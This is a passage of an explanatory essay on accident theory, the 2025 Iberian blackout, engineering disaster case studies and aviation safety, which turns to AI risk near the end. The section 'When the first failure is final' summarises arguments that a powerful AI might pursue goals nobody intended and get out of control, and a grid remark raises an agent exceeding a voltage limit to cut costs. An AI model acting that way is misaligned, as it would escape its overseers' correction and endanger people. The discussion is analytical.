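The cleanest test of Perrow's theory would compare plants whose staff are equally good but whose designs differ. Perrow would expect the complex, tightly coupled plants to have more system accidents, and extra safety devices to stop helping at some point. Researchers could test the rival theory by comparing plants that have the same design but different practices. If good practices reduced accidents of every kind and kept reducing them, Perrow's pessimism would look wrong.

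Either comparison is hard to make. Perrow says system accidents are rare but inevitable and gives no rate, so no accident-free record can contradict him. If the theory predicted one meltdown every 1,000 years of reactor operation, about 3,000 years without one would be good evidence against it. High-reliability research has the opposite weakness, because if an aircraft carrier has a terrible accident, defenders of the research can say that the carrier was no longer a high-reliability organisation.

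Researchers may also disagree about which accidents count as system accidents. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a critique of the theory, points out that an analyst can treat the interface between two parts as a part itself, so that a bad interaction counts as a component failure. Perrow finds four failures in the Three Mile Island accident, while the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, lists six.

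Some researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling directly. Perrow cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker as support for the theory. Any such study is hard to interpret because complex plants tend to have more equipment, and therefore more ordinary failures.

At least one of Perrow's predictions was also wrong. Soon after 2000, Perrow expected the growth of air travel to guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, though most would be preventable. Traffic kept growing, yet in 2017 no passenger died in a crash of a large commercial jet anywhere in the world. The arrival of the year 2000 had already surprised Perrow. Many computers mishandled the date, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

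Both theories may be partly right. A system's structure could determine how many dangerous interactions are possible, while good practice could determine how many of them lead to accidents. If so, we can't infer much from Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable about how rare a capable operator could make them.

### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, who tested the 27 missile-defence programs with John Knight, proposed a different account in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure to enforce a *safety constraint*, a rule that the system must never enter certain states. At Three Mile Island, one such constraint was that water must cover the core. Those responsible for enforcing it included the operators, the company that trained them and the regulator that approved the design.

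Leveson looks for where a controller's model of a process differs from the actual process. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators believed that the relief valve was shut when it was open. Leveson also asks whether a controller failed to act, took a harmful action, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too early or too late.

In this approach, an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts together can violate a constraint that belongs to the whole system. The approach also gives engineers more to do than Perrow's theory does. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Leveson addresses the same features of technology as Perrow, but that she is more confident that better engineering and organisation can deal with them.

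A more capable agent should be good at this kind of analysis. It could keep a better model of the process and test thousands of combinations of individually correct actions to find those that produce a bad result. Someone would still need to identify the right constraints, and the agent would need the authority to enforce them on equipment that other companies own.

### The Iberian blackout, second by second

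Much of the equipment involved in the blackout of 28 April 2025 worked as specified. A rise in voltage caused the collapse, and voltage depends on *reactive power*. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage nearby, while capacitors produce it and raise the voltage. A power line behaves like a coil when it is heavily loaded and can behave like a capacitor when it is lightly loaded.

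From 12:03 the voltage and frequency on the Iberian grid oscillated for about five minutes. Investigators later blamed the controls of one renewable power plant. At 12:19 a second, slower oscillation began, in which Iberia's generators swung against those of eastern Europe. The operators knew this pattern and how to treat it. They reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage. They also set the direct-current link with France to carry constant power.

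The oscillations stopped, but the current was now spread over more lines, so each line absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. At 12:32 the voltage on the main grid was still below 420 kilovolts, within Spain's limit of 435.

Then large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they produced less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose again.

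At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected plants producing 355 megawatts. The plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Nineteen seconds later 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts followed within two seconds. At 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronization with the rest of the European grid.

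Automatic defences then cut off customers, as they were designed to do when frequency falls. This made the overvoltage worse, because the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power. Bialek adds that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout. The ordinary lines to France opened at 12:33:21, but the direct-current link kept exporting Spanish power until 12:33:24 because of the setting the operators had chosen earlier. The collapse took less than a minute and a half.

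Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the investigators' simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia from the heavy spinning machinery that steadies a grid's frequency would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronized with Europe's.

The investigators never found out why most of the plants in the 928-megawatt group disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes their complaint that owners of some plants had no recordings of the fault. The overvoltage was also too short to count as a voltage violation under Europe's rules for classifying incidents, which require a violation to last more than 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the official report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

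### Whether the blackout was a normal accident

The blackout matches much of Perrow's description. Small weaknesses combined within seconds, and measures that solved one problem contributed to another. But Perrow's 1984 chart of industries puts power grids on the linear side, which shows how hard it is to judge complexity before an accident.

However, the blackout may not be a pure case of the kind of accident Perrow described, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, says that Spain had already faced persistent overvoltage, with frequent disconnections. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez) reports unstable voltages in the week before the blackout and on the morning of the blackout itself. Portugal also had a large share of renewable power,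 but its plants helped to control the voltage, and it had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down its grid.

Spain's competition regulator is still deciding who broke the rules. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), the regulator has calculated its first penalties, which are for minor infringements. Three cases are classed as very serious, including one against Redeia, the grid operator's parent company. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving the grid operator's case until last.

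Simulations give better evidence on what a different operator could have done. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) simulated the same kind of cascade on an invented grid with 2,000 nodes. They reproduced many of the conditions in Spain that day, such as a surplus of reactive power, and then reduced the output of renewable plants. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, and the region separated from its neighbours four seconds later.

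They then changed one condition at a time. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, none of them disconnected. When the plants somehow kept absorbing reactive power after disconnecting, the region took 40 seconds to separate instead of four. In a less stressed version of the grid, none of 57 simulations ended in a collapse. The cascade therefore depended on a particular combination of conditions, and removing one of them could stop or slow it.

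Albustami and Taha also wrote a program that takes a list of possible events and checks whether the voltage resulting from each would make other plants disconnect. They tested it in 318 simulations of the less stressed grid. It identified all 77 events that caused further disconnections and raised four false alarms. An operator with such a tool might have noticed before 12:32 that the grid was becoming fragile. But the program requires each plant's protection settings, or at least their possible range, and it checks only the events on its list.

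Faster thinking alone would have achieved less. Albustami and Taha cite the official finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the rise in voltage.

### Robust yet fragile

Spain's defences were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. Bialek notes that engineers had also studied low voltage much more than high voltage. This left the grid poorly protected against overvoltage, despite good protection against more familiar problems. The focus seems reasonable, since nobody in Europe had seen a blackout caused by overvoltage.

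The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle argued in 1999 that good design tends to produce this pattern, which they call *robust yet fragile*. Their example is a forest on a square grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, and each spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A planner can keep the forest nearly full and average losses low by cutting narrow firebreaks, placed close together where sparks are common. But if the sparks start landing elsewhere, or somebody leaves a gap in a firebreak, a fire can destroy a huge area.

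The reason is easier to see in a simplified version of their mathematics. Suppose disturbance i happens with probability pᵢ, and that spending rᵢ on protection against it reduces the damage to 1/rᵢ. The designer has a fixed budget R and wants to minimise the expected damage:

minimise Σ pᵢ/rᵢ, with Σ rᵢ = R

At the best allocation, moving a little money from one kind of protection to another doesn't change the expected damage. An extra unit spent on disturbance i reduces expected damage by pᵢ/rᵢ², so pᵢ/rᵢ² must be the same for every disturbance. Spending on each disturbance is therefore proportional to √pᵢ, and the damage it causes is proportional to 1/√pᵢ, so under the optimal design the rarest events do the most damage when they occur.

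For example, suppose a grid company has ten units to spend and shortages are 81 times as common as voltage surges. It does best by spending nine units on shortages and one on surges. Over 82 disturbances, the total damage is then 81/9 + 1/1, or 10, compared with 82/5, or 16.4, for an even split. If new solar farms make surges as common as shortages, the damage under the optimised split rises to 41/9 + 41/1, or about 45.6, while the damage under the even split stays at 16.4.

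A highly capable agent would estimate the probabilities better and notice sooner when they had changed. If it could move its protection quickly, it would avoid much of the damage. But a disturbance it had never thought of would get no protection.

Optimisation doesn't have to create this much fragility. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that if the designer of Carlson and Doyle's forest is averse to risk, and so gives extra weight to large losses, disastrous fires become far less likely. In the grid example, the even split is a cautious choice of this kind, and it causes 6.4 extra units of damage in normal times. Whether an agent accepts that extra damage depends on its instructions and on how much its owners mind it.

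### When speed uses up the slack

A faster operator can also make a system more tightly coupled. Perrow found that ships with radar still collided, partly because captains used it to go faster in fog. Radar made each journey safer at a given speed, but the extra speed offset some of that gain.

Similarly, the plants that cut their output before the blackout did so quickly, in response to schedule changes driven by the electricity market. ENTSO-E found that some plants had no limit on how fast they could change their output, and that the change was sometimes as abrupt as flipping a switch. A slower response would have given other equipment more time to adjust the voltage.

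Fast controllers can also disturb one another. Solar and wind farms connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software. Bialek writes that engineers mostly understand individual inverters but not what thousands of them do together, and gives the first oscillation that day as an example. If grid companies replaced human operators with many fast agents, they would add more such controllers. A single agent in charge of the whole grid could coordinate the controllers better, but its mistakes would reach every part of the grid.

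An agent that forecasts demand and voltage more accurately can save money by sending more power through the same lines and keeping fewer plants in reserve. Each step may be safe if the agent's model is correct, but it leaves less room for the model to be wrong. Spain's grid already had little room because its voltage could legally reach 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage.

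The investigators recommend that Spain apply the 420-kilovolt limit used elsewhere in Europe, even though its higher limit gave operators more freedom. A limit like this protects the safety margin only if the agent can't exceed it to make electricity cheaper.

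## What accident investigations show about what could have been known

Investigators spent months explaining the Iberian blackout, using recordings and simulations that nobody in the control room had at 12:32. What a better operator could have done depends on what people knew, or could have worked out, beforehand, and official inquiries are the best evidence of that. Sometimes they find that somebody knew of the danger and the people in charge went ahead anyway. Sometimes the facts that implied the danger were available but nobody put them together, and occasionally nobody had the crucial fact.

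In the cases below, an *ideal agent* means one that draws every correct conclusion from the information available at the time, but has no observations or measurements beyond those people had already made.

### Challenger: a warning that managers overrode

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. When a booster ignites, the pressure opens a small gap in each joint within about 0.6 seconds, and the O-ring has to spring outwards to seal it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that a compressed O-ring returns to its shape five times as fast at 75°F (24°C) as at 30°F (−1°C). The joint that failed was at about 28°F (−2°C). Hot gas leaked through it and eventually damaged the fuel tank.

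The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned against launching below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was far colder. Thiokol's managers supported them at first and then changed their minds. According to the Presidential Commission, the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the original advice. They also didn't know that NASA had restricted launches in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, or that a project manager had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, reports that Thiokol's engineers later testified that they had discussed problems with the joints for years.

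The data supported the engineers more strongly than people realised that night. Managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings, and saw no pattern because some of those launches had been warm. The Presidential Commission later plotted the undamaged flights as well. O-rings had shown heat damage on every launch below 61°F (16°C), but on only 4 of the 21 launches at or above that temperature.

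An ideal agent would have made that plot in minutes. But the engineers had reached the right recommendation without it, so a better forecast might not have changed the decision. The agent would have needed to persuade the managers or have the authority to stop the launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the Challenger disaster partly to people gradually accepting warning signs, as each shuttle that returned with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more normal. An agent that learns from outcomes could make the same mistake. By the rule of three, the shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a loss showed only that the loss rate was probably below one in eight.

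### Ariane 5: an assumption left over from another rocket

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had no use after lift-off.

The Ariane 5 rocket had two guidance units running identical software, most of it written for the older Ariane 4. One routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large.

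The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, which made this a common-cause failure. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

The programmers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three either could not get too large or had a wide safety margin, which was true on Ariane 4. The companies and agencies involved had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that flight path.

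An ideal agent could easily have prevented this accident. The flight path and the code were both available, and comparing them would have revealed the problem. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated signals would also have exposed it. Greater capability would probably have helped more with this accident than with any other discussed here. However, an agent that checked the software only against its written specification would have missed the fault, just as the engineers did.

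### The 737 MAX: assumptions about pilots

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia, and again in March 2019 in Ethiopia, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff.

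Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but it did not allow for repeated activations. It followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. AirInsight reports that Boeing rated the danger as "major", a category that did not require a more rigorous analysis. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, according to Fortune (2020). Indonesian investigators quoted in The Jakarta Post (2019) concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

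An ideal agent with access to Boeing's files would have noticed that a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, and that a trained pilot had already responded too slowly. It could have recommended comparing the readings from the two sensors, as Boeing's later redesign does.

The first crash resembles Ariane 5, but the second is closer to Challenger because people knew much more by then. The aircraft in the first crash, in Indonesia, had had the same problem the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to switch off the motor that MCAS controlled, and they landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

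### Chernobyl: a shutdown that increased the power

The Chernobyl reactor was unstable at low power, because more steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. To shut it down, operators lowered rods that absorb neutrons, each with a graphite section below it. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up.

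On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl ran a test at low power with almost all the control rods raised, then triggered an emergency shutdown. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. Soviet investigators later calculated that if too few rods were already in the core, a shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that the shutdown was probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

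The designers already knew about this flaw. Physicists had measured it in 1983 at a plant in Lithuania and during the start-up of the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer informed other plants and promised changes, but never made them. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur. A 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad was also evidence of weaknesses in the design, but Chernobyl's operators did not know what had caused it.

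The operators had much less information than the designers. Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation never mentioned that a shutdown could have the opposite effect. The engineer had helped run the test, so he was not a neutral witness. The computer that calculated whether enough rods were in the core took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk.

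Chernobyl is hard to classify because the designers knew about the flaw and did not fix it, but nobody seems to have worked out that the planned test could put the reactor into the state where the flaw was dangerous. An ideal agent with the 1983 measurements could have simulated the test and cancelled it, but one with only the operating manual would have had little reason to distrust the shutdown button.

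### The Comet: a test that strengthened what it tested

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications without knowing what had caused the breakup, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

Investigators put a whole Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the change in pressure on each flight. After the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, the cabin burst at the corner of a window. Repeated stress had caused *metal fatigue*, in which cracks form and spread under loads that the metal could easily bear once. The two aircraft that crashed had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

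De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue, and a section had survived 18,000 cycles of pressure, far more than the aircraft would experience in its working life. But engineers had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at about twice the normal pressure. The strength test had slightly stretched the metal around the window corners, and when the pressure dropped, the surrounding structure squeezed it. Squeezed metal resists cracking, so the test section lasted much longer than the cabins of aircraft in service.

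Engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century, but nobody had recognised that overloading the cabin in the earlier test made the later test misleading. An ideal agent might have suspected this from what metallurgists knew about stretched metal, but it could not have said how large the effect was. It could have found out by testing a second cabin that had never been overloaded.

### Aloha Airlines 243 and epistemic accidents

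On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot strip of the cabin tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the aircraft. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses this accident to argue that some disasters, which he calls *epistemic accidents*, happen because engineers rely on beliefs that are well founded but false.

Metal strips divided the 737's skin into ten-inch squares so that a tear would open a small flap and release the pressure gently. The design could withstand a crack up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack before it grew that large. They did not realise that tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack that bypassed the strips.

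Boeing's tests had not revealed this. Engineers cut into a pressurised cabin with 15-inch blades, because they expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade. They also pressurised half a cabin section 150,000 times, twice the number in the design life, and found no major cracks. But that section was new and properly glued, and they tested it in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had flown in warm, salty air, and faulty glue had let salt water get between its metal sheets. Boeing had also retested an old airframe, which performed as the calculations predicted.

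Downer argues that better testing can't fully solve this problem. No test reproduces every condition of real use, so engineers have to choose which conditions matter, and they base that choice on the same theory they are testing. If epistemic accidents are real, they should be most common in highly innovative systems. They should also tend to recur, because every aircraft built on the same false belief has the same weakness, and they should teach engineers something new.

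The example is less clear-cut than the idea it illustrates. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage. The FAA had ordered inspections of some of these joints six months before the accident, after a warning from Boeing, and a passenger noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody. Downer replies that the airline said it had followed the rules, and he argues that real maintenance is always messier than the ideal. People seem to have known that the joints could crack, but not how the cracks could join up.

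An ideal agent might have prevented the accident even if it could not have predicted it. It could have retired old aircraft earlier, inspected them more often, or tested a cabin that had spent years in Hawaii. All of these precautions cost money, and an agent that did not know which belief was false would have had to take similar ones against many dangers that did not exist.

| Accident | Missing or ignored fact | Who knew it beforehand | What an ideal agent could have done |
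|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Cold O-rings seal too slowly. | The booster company's engineers, but not the officials who approved the launch | Plotted all the flights, then persuaded the managers or stopped the launch |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | The new flight path made a number too large for the old software. | Nobody, though all the data existed | Compared the flight path with the code, or run a ground test |
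| 737 MAX, first crash, 2018 | One bad sensor could set off MCAS faster than pilots would respond. | Parts of it were in Boeing's files. | Compared two sensors and limited repeated activations |
| 737 MAX, second crash, 2019 | The same fault was likely to cause more crashes. | Boeing and the FAA | Grounded the aircraft |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | An emergency shutdown could increase the power. | The designers, but apparently not the operators | Fixed the rods, or simulated the test and cancelled it |
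| Comet, 1954 | An earlier test had strengthened the cabin section. | Nobody had recognised it. | Tested another cabin that had never been overloaded |
| Aloha 243, 1988 | Small cracks could suddenly join and bypass the safety strips. | Nobody, though people knew the joints could crack | Inspected more often, retired old aircraft or tested an aged cabin |

### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

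Even a careful calculation can omit something important. Nuclear weapons scientists made two famous calculations of this kind, one right and one wrong.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere by making the nitrogen in the air fuse. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the first atomic test. They compared how fast the hot air would lose energy by radiation with how fast fusion would heat it:

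S = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain from fusion

If S is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Fusion requires two nuclei to collide, and the radiation comes from electrons passing close to nuclei, so both rates grow with the square of the air's density. Density therefore cancels out, and S depends on the temperature. They found, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about fusion, that S fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and another process would have drained energy even faster. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

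On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7, about 60% of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 as well:

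lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

This reaction made extra tritium without using up the neutron. It requires a neutron with at least about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy, and the fusion in the bomb produced neutrons with 14 million. An ideal agent could have worked out from the known masses of the nuclei that the reaction was possible. The agent would have needed a laboratory measurement to learn how often it happened, and that measurement was feasible at the time.

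To rule out igniting the atmosphere, scientists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains under pessimistic assumptions, so their estimate of the fusion rate could be considerably wrong. To predict Bravo's yield, they had to include every important reaction at roughly the right rate. When an agent faces an unfamiliar danger, it is usually safer to check whether the danger can be ruled out under pessimistic assumptions than to rely on a precise forecast.

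But an overlooked reaction could have made the calculation about the atmosphere wrong too. An error as large as Bravo's would have exceeded the smallest margin of 1.6, although that margin applied only at temperatures no bomb could produce. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020) and thinks this record was not good enough to stake humanity's future on. He does not infer that such calculations are wrong half the time, which two examples could not show.

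### What inquiries leave out

These examples probably make the accidents look easier to prevent than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who were told how a historical event turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who were not told did. They were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator who knows that Challenger exploded because of an O-ring will find it hard to see the O-rings as one concern among thousands.

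Inquiries also study failures and rarely examine successes. Suppose engineers at an agency issue 1,000 serious warnings, and ten of them concern faults that later cause accidents. Every inquiry will find that managers ignored a warning. But if managers had stopped work after every warning, 990 of those stops would have prevented no accident. Judging the managers fairly, or whether a more capable agent would have done better, requires knowing about the other 990 warnings. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board notes that reviewers in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems that people seldom hear about.

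Managers made the same mistake with Challenger's O-rings when they looked only at flights with damage. A study of near misses and successes would show how often a warning sign occurs without an accident.

Investigators may also depend on information from people who want to avoid blame. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet delegation that explained Chernobyl to foreign experts in 1986 said the operators had broken safety rules, and the first international report largely accepted this. By 1992 the IAEA had learned that some of those rules had not existed, and it put more emphasis on the reactor's design, though it still thought the operators had made serious misjudgements.

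### How flying became safe

Airlines have learned more from their accidents than almost any other industry. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

| Period | Risk of death per passenger boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
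| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 in about fifty years, but individual years can still be bad. Two crashes, in South Korea in December 2024 and in India in June 2025, together killed more than 400 people.

Much of the progress in aviation safety came from investigators repeatedly finding out why an aircraft had crashed and regulators then ordering changes to every similar one. Better engines, weather radar and training also contributed. After the Comet crashes, manufacturers changed how they designed windows and tested cabins. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA required large aircraft to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The Aloha accident led to special inspections of ageing aircraft. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have also been able to report near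 misses confidentially to NASA, so the industry can learn from some errors that did not cause accidents.

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the inherent limits of tests and models should make it impossible to build airliners as reliable as today's. Downer attributes this reliability to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous number of flights. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so by the rule of three, a year without a certain kind of failure shows that it occurs on fewer than about one in ten million flights. Nuclear operators learn much more slowly because there are only a few hundred power reactors, of many designs. Downer therefore describes aviation's way of managing reliability as highly specific to that industry.

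The industry can also forget what it has learned. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, finds the accident ominous because it had become so rare for simple, preventable mistakes in manufacturing or maintenance to endanger a flight.

### When the first failure is final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can't make very powerful AI safe in the way they made aircraft safe. After an airliner crashes, investigators can study the wreckage. If an AI system more capable than humanity got out of control, they say, nobody would be left to fix the next version. Engineers can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but the method they develop has to work the first time on a system powerful enough to kill everyone.

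Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development with three kinds of engineering. Space probes often fail because engineers can't reach them after launch, and no test on Earth fully reproduces the conditions in space. Nuclear reactors have self-amplifying processes and a narrow margin between normal operation and disaster, and they can go wrong faster than people can respond. Computer security is hard because attackers search for the rare inputs that make a program misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI combines these difficulties, and that its developers understand their systems much less than reactor designers understand theirs.

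Their main concern is AI that deliberately pursues goals nobody intended, but the same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. An agent that releases a self-spreading microbe, for example, can't recall it to correct an error.

A calculation shows why it matters whether people get another try after a disaster. Suppose a new technology has 20 unknown flaws, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster the first time people use it at full scale. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. People who can survive failures can fix the flaws one at a time, as airlines did, but if the first disaster is final, they have to find the flaws beforehand. Finding and fixing 18 of them would raise the chance of success to about 90%. But if eight of the flaws appear only at full scale, even perfect tests at a smaller scale can't raise it above about 66%.

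Critics reply that people will learn a lot from smaller failures. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky often conflates the need to get the first critical attempt right with the claim that people can't learn much from experience before it. Christiano accepts only the first. On this view, less capable systems will fail in less harmful ways, developers can test for dangerous behaviour, and companies can expand a system's responsibilities gradually. Spaceflight offers some support. NASA's James Webb telescope had 344 parts or steps whose individual failure could have ended the mission, and it operates too far away for astronauts to repair it. After years of tests on the ground, it unfolded successfully in space on its only attempt.

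The accidents above support each side in part. Several followed clear warnings: O-rings had shown damage on earlier shuttle flights, physicists had measured the flaw in Chernobyl's rods, and a 737 MAX had nearly crashed the day before the first fatal crash. These warnings would have been enough to prevent the accidents if the people in charge had acted on them. A highly capable agent might be better at noticing such warnings, though its owners could still overrule it.

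But earlier successes can also mislead. Ariane 4 flew safely for years with the faulty guidance software because the rocket never gained horizontal speed fast enough to trigger the error. Before Castle Bravo, the United States had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but its fuel was liquid deuterium, with no lithium. More flights of Ariane 4, or more tests of the 1952 design, would not have revealed either problem.

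Gradual deployment therefore helps most when the small version can fail in the same way as the large one. Testers can sometimes arrange this, as the Ariane engineers could have done by feeding the new flight path into the old guidance unit. They are less likely to succeed when they don't know which difference between the versions matters, or when the danger depends on abilities that the smaller system lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI to differ from its predecessors in many such ways, while Christiano expects more of the important problems to show up early. We can't tell from past accidents who is right about AI, because both patterns occur in the record.

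## How today's AI agents fail as they become more capable

An AI agent today is usually a language model working in a loop. It reads the situation, takes a step such as running a command, checks the result and repeats. Such agents beat human experts at some tasks and fail at others that a new employee could do. These failures are common enough for researchers to study, and a new generation of agents arrives every few months, so researchers can also see how the failures change as agents become more capable.

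### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent must perform 1,000 switching operations to restart a blacked-out grid, and a single mistake trips the grid again. If it gets each operation right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n of them with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.99%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To succeed in 99 restarts out of 100, it can make only about one mistake in 100,000 operations.

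Recovering from mistakes changes these numbers a lot. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step, and c the share of mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before they do harm. The chance of success becomes

(1 − ε(1 − c))ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, an agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten succeeds about 90% of the time, the same as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. But some mistakes can't be repaired. If one mistake in 20 is of this kind, the agent can succeed at most about 95% of the time, even if it repairs all the others.

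The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. An agent that has understood the restart plan may get all 1,000 operations right. One that has misunderstood it will probably get many wrong, and it will check its work against the same misunderstanding.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It times skilled humans on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to each agent's success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's success rate predicted by the curve is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

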